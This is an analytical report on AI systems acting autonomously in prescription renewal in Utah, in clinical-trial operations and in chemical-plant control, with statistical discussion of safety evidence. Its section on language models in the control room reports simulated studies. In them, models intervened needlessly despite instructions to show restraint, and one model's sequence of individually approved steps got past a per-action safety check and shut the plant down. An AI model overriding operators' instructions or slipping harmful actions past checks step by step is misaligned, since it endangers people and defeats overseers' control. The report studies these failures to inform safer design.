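The doctors' agreement with the AI doesn't prove that its renewals are safe either, because they judged each one from the information the AI had gathered. The woman whose hospital had stopped her lisinopril could therefore count as a case of agreement. A better test would follow patients for several months and compare their hospital visits and missed doses with those of similar patients who renewed the usual way. The pilot agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm it learns of but doesn't provide for a comparison group.

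### What a clean record can rule out

On the same page, the AI office reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. How much this means depends on the number of cases. If the true chance of a serious incident is p per case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in N cases is

(1 − p)ᴺ.

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05 gives, for large N,

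p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3/N.

If there are no serious incidents in 250 cases, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. If there are none in the 1,000 cases of phase two, the upper limit is 0.3%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals a year would lead to 300 serious incidents a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases without a serious incident. These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower.

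The bound also holds only if someone notices and reports every incident. If a patient on a blood thinner has a stomach bleed six weeks after a renewal, the hospital may not know that an AI system was involved. If only one in ten serious incidents were reported to the state, the bound for 250 cases would rise from 1.2% to 12%.

A bigger problem is that good results in phase one reflect the decisions of both the AI and the doctors. The doctors held back the renewals they doubted, so the cases most likely to go wrong may never have reached a pharmacy. Phase two would give the first direct evidence of how well the AI decides on its own, though even then an audit might catch some mistakes before they caused harm.

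The office also mentions an outside security test that found potential weaknesses when someone deliberately tried to misuse the system. It concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances.

### The medical board's call for a halt

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live, even though the agreement included a promise to share performance results with the board. In a letter dated 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

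The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce wrote in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was approving every renewal. It also objected that the board had drafted its letter outside a public meeting. It invited board members to help review the data, and the two sides have since set up a joint working group.

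The state's answer was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it did not address the board's main worry about renewals without a doctor. The board also overlooked how refills are often handled when its letter compared the AI with a doctor who carefully reassesses the patient each time. The AI office points out in its memorandum that in many practices a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with limited review of recent tests. Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill, for 30 days or the quantity last supplied, without the prescriber's permission.

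Other critics share the board's view of renewals. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions made without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) wrote to the AI office that a state cannot safely treat renewal as a low-risk administrative task. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the medical board, told the Associated Press (2026) that he often finds a patient's condition has changed after six months, and that the eligible drugs include blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer.

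The AI office responded to some of these criticisms in its May memorandum. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the state has since dropped it. For three blood thinners (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel), it wanted the AI to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures before each refill, and to escalate if the patient answered yes to any question. Patients would also need a doctor's visit at about 90 days, reviews twice a year and current laboratory results. The office proposed similar visits and tests for long-term prednisone, a steroid, and for chlorthalidone, a diuretic. These precautions are sensible, but the memorandum does not mention ticagrelor, another drug on the list that raises the risk of bleeding.

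### The case for access

All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal to the state. The AI office cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. A new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the AI can handle a request in minutes at any hour.

Supporters often say that failure to take medicines as prescribed is linked to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The pilot could prevent only a fraction of these. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, including being unable to afford the drug. Other people forget their tablets or choose not to take them. After three months, the AI office had anecdotal reports of benefits, such as help in several languages, but no robust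 evidence. It had scheduled most measurements of the benefits for later phases.

The office considered requiring Doctronic to either retrieve each patient's full health record or arrange a free video appointment. This would have addressed the AI's main weakness, but could have excluded people with no regular doctor, whom the pilot is most likely to help. The office instead recommended that Doctronic offer both options by the second visit and record why any patient declined.

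The office reasoned that the drug list already excludes most of the medicines for which a medical record matters, and that several ordinary ways of renewing a prescription use no better information. The second argument is only partly convincing, as the office half concedes. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. The office also accepts that records are most informative for long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. A free video appointment seems a modest requirement for the riskier drugs, even if it would be excessive for allergy tablets.

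### Mello's qualified support

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who sits on the state's advisory group on healthcare AI, takes a position between the state's and the board's. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, she argued in JAMA Health Forum in March 2026 that the pilot "deserves thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand". She considers most of the eligible drugs low risk.

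One of her concerns was the evidence. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), there was little information about the system's performance before launch and no plan for an independent evaluation afterwards. The main study in Doctronic's application compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%, but the company's researchers wrote the study, and it tested diagnosis rather than renewals. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who wants states to license medical AI much as they license doctors, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Testing the AI on old renewal requests with known outcomes, for example, would have provided such data without risk to patients.

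Mello also worried about who would pay for a mistake. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The AI office agreed that this was unacceptable for a system that helps issue prescriptions, and proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state's slides list changes to the terms among the improvements to the pilot.

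Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. But insurance does not determine who is at fault when the AI, the named prescriber and the pharmacist have each played a part. Mello notes in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not resolved such questions, mostly because nobody has yet brought them to court.

Her other concerns are harder to fix with a contract. Doctors often use an expiring prescription as a reason to see a patient, and the visit can uncover unrelated problems. She also warns of "scope creep", in which one approval quickly leads to a much larger role for AI than anyone intended. Pavelle hopes to add some injectable drugs once the system has proved safe, and Oskowitz told the Associated Press that he would also like the AI to order and interpret tests.

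It is unclear whether federal regulators will intervene. Doctronic considers its system part of the practice of medicine, which states oversee. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. An FDA spokesperson said that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, which is hard to reconcile with how UpDoc describes its product.

### Developments since July 2026

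In early July, Doctronic told the Associated Press that it expected to move soon to fully automated refills. Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in phase one seven months after it began, so either fewer than 250 patients had used it (little more than one a day) or the state had kept doctors reviewing renewals for longer than the agreement requires. There appears to have been no public announcement since then that the AI has begun issuing renewals without prior approval.

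Utah says it has started an independent review, as Mello wanted, but no results appear to have been published so far. Doctronic planned to publish peer-reviewed studies before the end of 2026.

The wider programme has grown faster than the evidence on it. The state's slides mention about 40 proposals for new healthcare pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, October 2026) listed pilots by Doctronic, Legion and two more companies, Nolla and August AI, and reported that Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. Doctronic's original 12 months ended later that month, so it would have needed an extension from the state to continue under the waiver.

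## Agents in the running of clinical trials

Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for drugs that regulators have already approved. To win approval, a company must show in clinical trials that a drug works and is reasonably safe. Agents now help run those trials. A mistake in a trial can mislead doctors about a drug and so affect everyone who later takes it, whereas a mistaken renewal in Utah affects one patient.

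Much of the work of running a clinical trial is checking data. Buntz describes research from Tufts University and an industry group which found that the average phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, collected about 5.96 million data points in 2025, 67% more than in 2020. Staff at the participating hospitals and clinics (sites) enter the data, and the drug company behind the trial (the sponsor) uses monitors to check it. The researchers classified nearly a third of the procedures and related data as non-core or non-essential, and suggested that AI may weaken the incentive to collect less.

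### What agents do in a trial

Agents check trial data for missing or contradictory entries, draft questions to sites and prepare progress reports. Medable, which makes trial software, has built an agent for monitors, who otherwise have to search more than a dozen systems. A monitor can ask it which problems at a site are most urgent and do other work while it prepares the answer.

At eClinical Solutions, whose software puts trial data into a standard format, agents write the conversion programs from a specification and run them. A mistake in one of these programs can affect every patient's data. Suppose a patient takes her first dose on 10 March and a site records that a side effect began on "03/04", meaning 3 April. If the program reads this as 4 March, the side effect will seem to have started before the treatment, and no one will attribute it to the drug.

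Companies that sell agents have proposed limits on what the agents should do alone. In *Setting the Limits of Autonomy with Autonomous Agents for Clinical Research* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2025), two Medable executives want people to review all regulatory filings, all changes to the trial's written plan (the protocol) and all reports of serious adverse events. An adverse event is any unwanted medical problem during a trial, whatever its cause. The executives would let agents do the first round of data cleaning and prepare interim safety summaries with minimal human intervention. This boundary is less safe than it looks, because the people who make the important decisions may rely on those summaries, and even a careful reviewer can't assess an event that a summary leaves out.

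### One missing adverse event

Pamela Tenaerts, Medable's chief medical officer, told Buntz that the company's agent detects, for example, when a patient has started a new medicine but the safety system contains no adverse event from the same time.

Suppose a patient in an arthritis drug trial starts taking loperamide, a common treatment for diarrhoea. A nurse enters the new medicine in the trial's data system, but nobody reports diarrhoea. The agent compares the records and finds the mismatch. It should then check for explanations other than a missed report, such as diarrhoea that began before the trial or an entry under "stomach upset". If it finds none, it drafts a query asking why the patient started loperamide on 12 March.

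The monitor decides whether to send the query. The nurse then asks the patient, who may have bought the tablets for a holiday and never needed them. If she did have diarrhoea, the doctor in charge at the site decides how serious it was and whether the trial drug could have caused it. The wording of the query also matters, because a request to "add the missing adverse event" might lead a busy nurse to record diarrhoea that never happened.

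One unreported case of diarrhoea rarely changes the result of a trial, but the same omission at every site could. Fifty human monitors at fifty sites will probably overlook different things, whereas a single agent may check every site. If that agent doesn't flag loperamide, a common diarrhoea medicine, it would miss the same side effect everywhere, and the trial would understate how often the drug being tested causes diarrhoea. A sponsor could test for this by planting known discrepancies, much as Ghafouri planted faults in the logs of clinical agents.

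An agent that flags too much also causes problems. Tenaerts points out that if sponsors become much better at sending queries, the sites have to handle them. The head of TransCelerate BioPharma, the industry group behind the data study, says the sites are already understaffed.

### How much autonomy the agents have

In August 2026, software companies told Buntz that people remain in charge. Tenaerts said that "most of what the agent does isn't autonomous". Venu Mallarapu of eClinical Solutions said that no agent acts directly without human approval, and that he knew of no customer whose agents both process trial data and make decisions with no human involved.

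This testimony comes from vendors, who have an interest in reassuring their customers and regulators, and Mallarapu was speaking only about his own company's clients. Whether it holds also depends on what counts as an action. eClinical's agents write and run their conversion programs before a person reviews the output, so the person approves the result rather than each tool call. Tenaerts said that users can watch Medable's agent work but don't always do so. In practice, people approve the final step before it is taken but rarely supervise the earlier steps live.

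Human review can still work well if the reviewer can trace how the agent reached its result. Mallarapu says his company's log records what triggered the agent, which versions of the data and the agent produced the output, and what the reviewer decided, when and why. A sponsor could use such a log to find reviewers who approve everything within seconds, which would be a warning sign because people often miss errors when they review many outputs.

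Human oversight of AI in clinical trials appears to be common but not universal. Medidata, another trial software company, commissioned the research firm Everest Group to survey 200 senior decision-makers at drug companies and the contractors that run trials for them. One-third of the organisations used AI in a handful or a majority of their trials, and 63% said they mandate human oversight. Of those using AI in trial operations, 82% had at most 18 months of experience with it. The survey covered AI in general, so the remaining 37% are not necessarily using agents without supervision. They may use simple tools that need little supervision, or have staff who check the output without a formal rule.

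The Pistoia Alliance, a life sciences industry group, polled about 300 professionals at its conference in April 2026, and 30% of organisations claimed to have adopted AI throughout the enterprise. Attendees are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, so the figure for the industry may be lower.

### Finding patients

AI is also used to screen patients by comparing their records with a trial's entry requirements. In *Manual vs AI-Assisted Prescreening for Trial Eligibility Using Large Language Models* (2025), Unlu and colleagues tested this at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. They randomly assigned about 4,500 possible candidates for a heart failure trial to screening by staff alone or by staff using an AI tool. The tool retrieved passages from each patient's notes and used GPT-4 to answer set questions about them.

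Screening identified 458 patients as eligible in the AI-assisted group, of whom 35 enrolled, and 284 in the manual group, of whom 19 enrolled. The researchers formed the groups at random, so both should have contained about the same number of eligible people. The staff working by hand must therefore have missed or never reached many of them, unless many of the patients identified in the AI-assisted group did not qualify. Only 54 people enrolled, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The tool was also barely an agent, since it followed a fixed sequence and did not enrol anyone itself.

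Faster screening can make a trial less representative. Suppose that 1,000 people qualify for a trial, of whom 700 have detailed medical records and 300 have patchy ones because they rarely see a doctor. If the software finds 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, it selects 630 and 150 people. The share with patchy records falls from 30% to

150 / 780 ≈ 19%.

The sponsor would see 780 candidates and might consider the software a success. The comparison between the drug and the control would still be fair, because the trial randomly assigns whoever enrols to one or the other. But doctors would learn less about how the drug works in people with little access to care, who may be sicker or take other medicines. The Milken Institute (2026) told the FDA that its main concern about new kinds of trial was the system's persistent failure to enrol enough people from real-world populations.

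### The FDA's real-time trials

On 28 April 2026 the FDA announced two "real-time clinical trials". The project only speeds up reporting. No agent chooses treatments, enrols patients or changes the protocol, though headlines such as Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* could give the impression that AI runs the trials.

AstraZeneca's phase 2 trial, TRAVERSE, involves patients with previously untreated mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer. Amgen's smaller phase 1b trial, STREAM-SCLC, involves patients with a form of lung cancer. When the FDA made its announcement, it had received and validated signals from AstraZeneca's trial, while Amgen was still choosing its sites.

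Normally, staff copy data from medical records into a trial database, the sponsor combines the data from all the sites, and the FDA receives the results after the trial or phase ends. In the new trials, software from Paradigm Health takes data directly from health records and other sources, checks it against criteria that the FDA and the sponsor have agreed on, and sends them both any signals that meet those criteria. Examples of these signals include a fever, a hospital admission, or a scan showing that a tumour has shrunk, according to Marty Makary, then the head of the FDA (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials*).

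Makary said that regulators could see "exactly what is happening" with these agreed signals. Kent Thoelke, Paradigm's chief executive, gave a more limited account in *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot* (Schell, 2026), saying that the FDA receives "predefined signal metadata" and does not want patient-level data or a raw feed of medical records. It is unclear how much the FDA would learn about one patient's fever under this arrangement. "Real time" also overstates the speed, since Paradigm Health (2026) promises to share data in days rather than months.

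People still make the decisions. Thoelke said that the sponsor remains accountable and that existing safety obligations still apply, and Amgen's chief medical officer, Paul Burton, said that getting data faster does not change the standard of evidence. Thoelke hopes that agents will do more of the checking of trial data against the original medical records. This could save monitors a lot of travel, but if similar models extract the data and check them, both may make the same mistakes.

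The promised savings are speculative. Makary told reporters that 45% of the time between a phase 1 trial and an application to the FDA is "dead time" spent on paperwork and other administration. Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer, saw an opportunity to cut total trial time by as much as 20% to 40%. If both figures cover the same period, a 40% cut would require eliminating almost nine-tenths of the dead time. Faster reporting alone is unlikely to do that, because it does not speed up patient recruitment or contract negotiations with hospitals.

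Some of the delay is useful. Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026), in *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, argue that raw data often mislead until somebody corrects errors and accounts for other events that affected patients. They also see meetings between companies and the FDA as valuable rather than a source of delay. As lawyers who help companies deal with the FDA, they have an interest in those meetings. Their point about raw data is sound, though, because an early report of a shrinking tumour is less useful if a second radiologist later measures the tumour differently.

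### What has happened to the wider pilot

Alongside the two trials, the FDA proposed a broader pilot of AI in early-phase trials, with selection criteria due in July and participants in August. Makary and Walsh left the agency within weeks. The FDA extended the public comment deadline from 29 May to 29 June and received almost 240 responses, according to *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

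Many respondents to the FDA's *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026) could not tell what the pilot was for. The biotechnology trade group BIO asked whether the FDA mainly wanted real-time reporting or wider use of AI. The confusion is understandable, because the request does not mention real-time reporting. It asks about recruitment, dose selection, adaptive designs and how to detect drift. BIO also wanted the FDA to explain how it would distinguish AI that supports a human decision from AI that makes one. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy doubted that a pilot of three to six months could produce meaningful results.

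Companies seem interested. In June, Paradigm Health (2026), which would profit from their taking part, reported discussions with more than 20 large drug companies and more than 10 smaller ones. But no selected participants appear to have been announced publicly. *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*, Schell's 3 November review of the year's federal initiatives, still listed only the original two trials and the request for comments in its entry on real-time trials. Schell added that nobody had yet shown a meaningful reduction in development time. The Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot, which the FDA (2026) opened to applications in September, is a separate programme.

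### Keeping treatments secret

Many trials are blinded, which means that neither the patients nor the staff know who is receiving the drug. People who know may judge symptoms differently. Tobolowsky and Valentine ask how the FDA could discuss an early signal with a sponsor without revealing results that the sponsor isn't supposed to know. They also ask what would happen if the FDA disagreed with the trial's safety monitoring board, the independent experts who may examine results while everyone else remains blinded.

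An agent inside the sponsor's company could cause a similar leak. To investigate the patient on loperamide, it might look up which treatment she was receiving and mention it in its query to the monitor. The best protection is to block the agent's access to treatment assignments, which fits IMDA's advice to limit an agent's tools instead of relying on instructions. If the drug has a recognisable effect, such as slowing the pulse, an agent that reads all the data could still work out who is taking it.

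### Could an agent adjust a trial itself?

An adaptive trial changes as results come in, for example by dropping a dose that isn't working or assigning more patients to the treatment that seems best. In Barbadora and Rosner's *Next Steps in Artificial Intelligence*, the medical futurist Bertalan Meskó suggested that an agent could monitor such a trial continuously, identify treatments that are doing badly, and propose changes or even carry them out "under predefined rules". He expected limited uses of agents like this within five to ten years.

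The proposal has to overcome the many false successes that an agent would produce if it watched the results continuously and acted when they looked good. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of concluding that a useless drug works. If they test the results five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as one test passes the usual threshold (p < 0.05), that chance rises to about 14%. It is about 19% with ten tests and about 37% with 100.

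Statisticians limit the risk of a false positive from repeated testing by making each test stricter. With five equally spaced tests, a threshold of about p < 0.016 for each test keeps the overall risk at 5%. They need to choose the rule before anyone sees the results, because the right threshold depends on how the trial will use those results.

Changing the proportion of patients assigned to each treatment during a trial can also make a drug appear to work when it doesn't. Suppose a drug has no effect, but an agent responds to random variation in the early results by assigning 80% of later patients to it instead of 50%. Meanwhile, the sites begin to enrol healthier people, so the recovery rate rises from 30% to 50% regardless of treatment.

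| Patients | Recovered on the drug | Recovered on the control |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 15 of 50 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Next 100 | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All 200 | 55 of 130 (42%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |

The drug seems to help because more of the healthier patients received it. Comparing patients only within each period removes the error, but this becomes difficult if the agent changes the treatment proportions every day. A sudden change could also undermine blinding, since staff who notice that most new patients are getting the same treatment may guess that it is working better.

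Not every change has to be planned in advance. Researchers can test the patients from before and after a change separately and combine the results, for example with

Z = (Z₁ + Z₂) / √2,

where Z₁ and Z₂ measure the strength of the evidence in each group. If the drug does nothing and each test is valid, Z behaves like an ordinary test result, even if somebody used the first group's results to redesign the rest of the trial. So an unplanned change does not automatically ruin the statistics. However, the researchers must fix the formula in advance and leave the first group's data alone afterwards. If the agent has changed the dose and the type of patient along the way, it may also be hard to say what the trial has proved.

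Meskó's condition that the rules be set in advance is therefore essential, but it leaves the agent with less to do. If the rules fully determine each change, an ordinary program can apply them, as UpDoc's fixed rule does in setting insulin doses. The agent could still check that the data are complete and draft the documents. If the rules leave room for judgement, the sponsor has to show that the agent's judgement doesn't produce too many false successes.

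One way to measure how often an agent would declare a useless drug successful is to run an unchanging version of the agent through 10,000 simulated trials of such a drug. If the true rate were 5%, this would measure it to within about 0.4 percentage points. But the simulation has to include everything the agent can see, which is feasible for a table of test results but much harder for doctors' notes. Each new version of the foundation model would also require a new test.

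These questions will matter more if adaptive trials become more common. In October 2026, ARPA-H launched SURPASS, a programme whose full name refers to simulation and adaptive trials (The Cancer Letter, *ARPA-H launches SURPASS program to accelerate clinical trials*, 2026). The American health department is also considering ending the traditional system of separate phases (Jensen, *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*, 2026). Without breaks between phases, more of the important decisions would be made while a trial is running.

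The FDA's proposed pilot concerns early-phase trials. A typical first trial gives a small group of patients a low dose and raises it for the next group if the side effects are tolerable. It aims to find a safe dose rather than prove that the drug works, so wrongly concluding that the drug works matters less than in later trials. But an error can injure someone much sooner. If an agent dismissed the loperamide as a routine medicine, the next group might receive a higher dose of a drug that was already making people ill.

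## A chemical plant run by a learned controller

It is easier to let software act alone in a chemical plant than in a clinical trial, because a plant's instruments usually show the effect of an adjustment within minutes or hours, while a bad adjustment to a trial might go unnoticed for months. One plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has let software act alone for several years. On 17 January 2022, an AI controller took over two valves on a distillation column there and ran them for 35 days.

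Yokogawa (2022) announced the result jointly with JSR, which then owned the plant. Yokogawa, an automation company, had developed the controller with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The two companies called the result a world first, based on Yokogawa's own survey. JSR sold the business in April 2022 and it became ENEOS Materials, which formally adopted the controller in March 2023. In 2026 an ENEOS manager said the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa. Almost everything known about the case comes from the companies involved.

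### Two valves that nobody could automate

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. This one purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. It runs on waste heat from elsewhere in the plant, supplemented with steam. Waste heat saves energy but is unstable, and product quality falls if the liquid level in the column gets too high or too low. Operators therefore adjusted two waste-heat valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

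Most plants automate such work with PID control, which sets a valve from the error e, the gap between a measurement and its target:

valve position = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃(de/dt).

The three terms depend on how large the error is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. This works well when one valve governs one measurement. In Yokkaichi, two valves affected both the level and the use of waste heat, and rain or a change in the raw material could upset the whole process at once. A more advanced method, model predictive control, uses a mathematical model of the process to plan several moves ahead, but it works poorly when the plant stops behaving like the model. *From Automation to Autonomy*, a Yokogawa presentation (Chai, 2026), reports that earlier attempts with both predictive control and fixed rules had failed.

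### Learning by trial and error

Yokogawa used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. At each step it observes the process, moves a valve and receives a score, called the reward. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the next reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

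In an invented example, the software loses one point for each percentage point the level is off target and one for each tonne of steam used. A cautious setting keeps the level 1 percentage point off target and uses 2 tonnes of steam per step, so it scores −9 over three steps. Opening the waste-heat valves wide cuts steam use to 1 tonne per step, but the level drifts off target by 1 percentage point, then 4, then 7, for a total of −15 if γ is 1. This second choice scores better on the first step but much worse over all three. A PID controller can't make this comparison, but a learned controller can learn through practice which choice scores better over time.

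The method depends heavily on how engineers design the reward. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor whose group worked on the algorithm, called this design the key to reinforcement learning in Yokogawa's announcement (2023). If engineers leave valve wear out of the reward, for example, the controller isn't trained to limit it.

### Eighteen months of preparation

Trial and error on a real column would be dangerous, so the controller learned on a simulator of the plant. According to Chai, training took only 30 to 40 learning cycles. Engineers then ran the controller on past operating data, partly to see what it would have done when problems occurred. They also ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether its instructions made sense.

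For the next six months, operators reviewed each of the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. The controller then began to move the valves itself, under live supervision. The whole project involved two valves and took a year and a half, including the 35 days.

The controller had to stay within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms, emergency shutdown system and interlocks, which block unsafe operations, remained active, and operators could switch the AI off and return to normal control. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," the ENEOS manager told the conference, according to Control Global.

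In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators called several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Apparently none did, since ENEOS reports no manual takeover. They were right to leave it alone, but operators can't easily tell whether an unfamiliar move is clever or a mistake, so it helps a great deal if the plant's safety doesn't depend on their being able to.

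### What the plant measured

ENEOS reports that the column made no substandard product during the 35 days. Over the following year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, the controller used 40% less steam than manual control. It keeps the liquid within 5% of the target level, and the staff would like to narrow this to 2%.

The 40% saving applies only to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not to the whole plant. It comes from a before-and-after comparison, so a change in output or raw material could account for part of it. Still, the saving is large, and the obvious cause is that the controller was built to use more waste heat.

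The four years are much better evidence of reliability than the 35 days. By the arithmetic used for Utah's renewals, 35 days without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as one every 12 days. Four years without a failure would lower that limit to about one every 16 months. This assumes that failures occur at random and that ENEOS is right that the model has caused no problems.

### Whether it kept learning

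The companies' accounts are not fully consistent about whether the model changed after a maintenance shutdown. In 2023 they said that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown. Yokogawa later said that a new, more stable version started work after the shutdown, in April 2022. Chai's slides list zero model changes, but add that the model "learned new process dynamics after plant modification" in its second year.

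Most likely, the model stays fixed while it runs and engineers occasionally replace it. The staff said that they were building a new model and could go straight back to the current one if the new one didn't work, which suggests that the current model isn't constantly changing. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) also describes Yokogawa training a model on a simulator and then installing it at the customer's site. If so, the controller is a static model in the terms of Europe's draft rule on drug manufacturing, because it responds to the weather without learning from it. The version with the long record would also be different from the one that ran for 35 days.

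Yokogawa (2025) later announced a larger deployment, in which several coordinated AI agents were controlling part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Early results showed that use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs unwanted gases) fell by 10% to 15% and electricity use by about 5%, according to Oilfield Technology's *Aramco and Yokogawa achieve a major milestone*, though the evaluation was still under way.

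### Language models in the control room

The Yokkaichi controller can only move two valves. A language model could in principle read alarms, work out what has gone wrong and choose among many responses, which is closer to an operator's job. Researchers have tested this mostly in simulation.

In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) put language models in charge of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant that becomes unstable if left alone. The models supervised ordinary automatic controls. They could change nine targets, switch on ready-made control loops, run one of four prepared procedures, shut the plant down or do nothing, but they could not operate valves directly. Software checked each proposal against fixed limits and simulated the effects of most proposals over the next six hours.

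Each system faced 13 situations three times, for 39 runs of 48 simulated hours each. In 15 of those runs, the right response was to do nothing.

| System in charge | Emergency shutdowns in 39 runs | Needless interventions in 15 runs | Correct final diagnosis | Average production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic automatic control | 15 | 0 | – | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
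| Nine fixed rules | 0 | 4 | 8% | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 67% | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 69% | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 38% | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 64% | 1,058 |

The language models prevented nearly all the shutdowns that occurred under basic control, but so did nine fixed rules and full conventional control. Full conventional control also achieved more production and made no needless interventions. The models' advantage was in identifying the cause of a problem, which supports using them to advise operators more than giving them control. ENEOS, by contrast, chose its task by looking for a process that conventional control could not handle.

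The models intervened in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no intervention, despite instructions to show restraint and an exact forecast that the plant would be fine for the next six hours. Clinical agents had a similar fault in CliniCARE-Bench, where they answered questions that could not be answered from the record. Most of the interventions at the plant were harmless, but in one run GLM-5.2 took five steps to fix a disturbance that would have corrected itself. Each step passed the safety check because the check covered only one action at a time and only six hours ahead. Together, the steps drained a vessel and shut the plant down almost seven hours after the last one.

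The test conditions were also favorable. The forecasts started from the exact state of the plant and accounted for the disturbance affecting it, which would be impossible in a real control room.

A simulated distillation column provides a more direct comparison with Yokkaichi. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash set purity targets every five minutes, while model predictive control handled the detailed control. When the column started far from its usual conditions and had to reach its targets, adding the language model cut the error to about a third of that with predictive control alone. When the column was already on target and had to stay there as its feed changed, a task much more like the one in Yokkaichi, adding the language model made the error about ten times larger.

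The trouble arose partly because the model sometimes used the column's drifted state as its new target. This happened in six of ten runs under one set of conditions, and in none after Rosenthal changed one line of the prompt. A safety check that simulated 30 minutes ahead missed the early drift because each small step looked safe, but it stopped the drift from going much further.

The check also caused problems because the purity target sat exactly on one of the safety limits, so tiny overshoots counted as violations. These overshoots accounted for 534 of the check's 590 interventions, and under one set of conditions the check ended all 50 runs at the first step. Hard limits are a good safeguard, but engineers have to leave room between the limit and the plant's operating target.

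Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, used language-model agents to recover from faults in a mixing unit and a stirred reactor, again in simulation. If the agents could not find an acceptable plan in time, a separate safety system took over. Alhazmi mentions an earlier experiment with a laboratory temperature loop, but that is very different from a working plant. So far, the evidence from real equipment comes from narrow learned controllers.

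### Why the column is an easier case than a medicine

Continuous measurement limits the harm from mistakes in Yokkaichi. If the controller opens a valve too far, the level starts to move and the controller can reverse the change. Automated insulin pumps also benefit from quick feedback. Because the controller in Yokkaichi operates only two valves, engineers can test the extremes of what it might do, which they could not do for an agent free to order any drug in a hospital.

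An independent shutdown system matters most for rare, serious errors. Suppose the controller made a dangerous error every 16 months, and the shutdown system failed on one such occasion in 1,000. Both would fail together about once in

16 × 1,000 = 16,000 months,

or roughly 1,300 years. Nobody could show that the controller alone was that safe without running it for millennia. But the multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. A stuck level gauge that misled both of them would make the true figure far worse.

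Yokogawa says it also wants to develop this kind of control for the pharmaceutical industry, where the argument is weaker. An emergency shutdown responds to dangers that a sensor can detect, such as high pressure. It can prevent an explosion in a drug factory, but not the release of a batch with an impurity that no instrument measures. A controller that saves energy by running closer to the limits could make such an impurity more likely while every reading stays normal.

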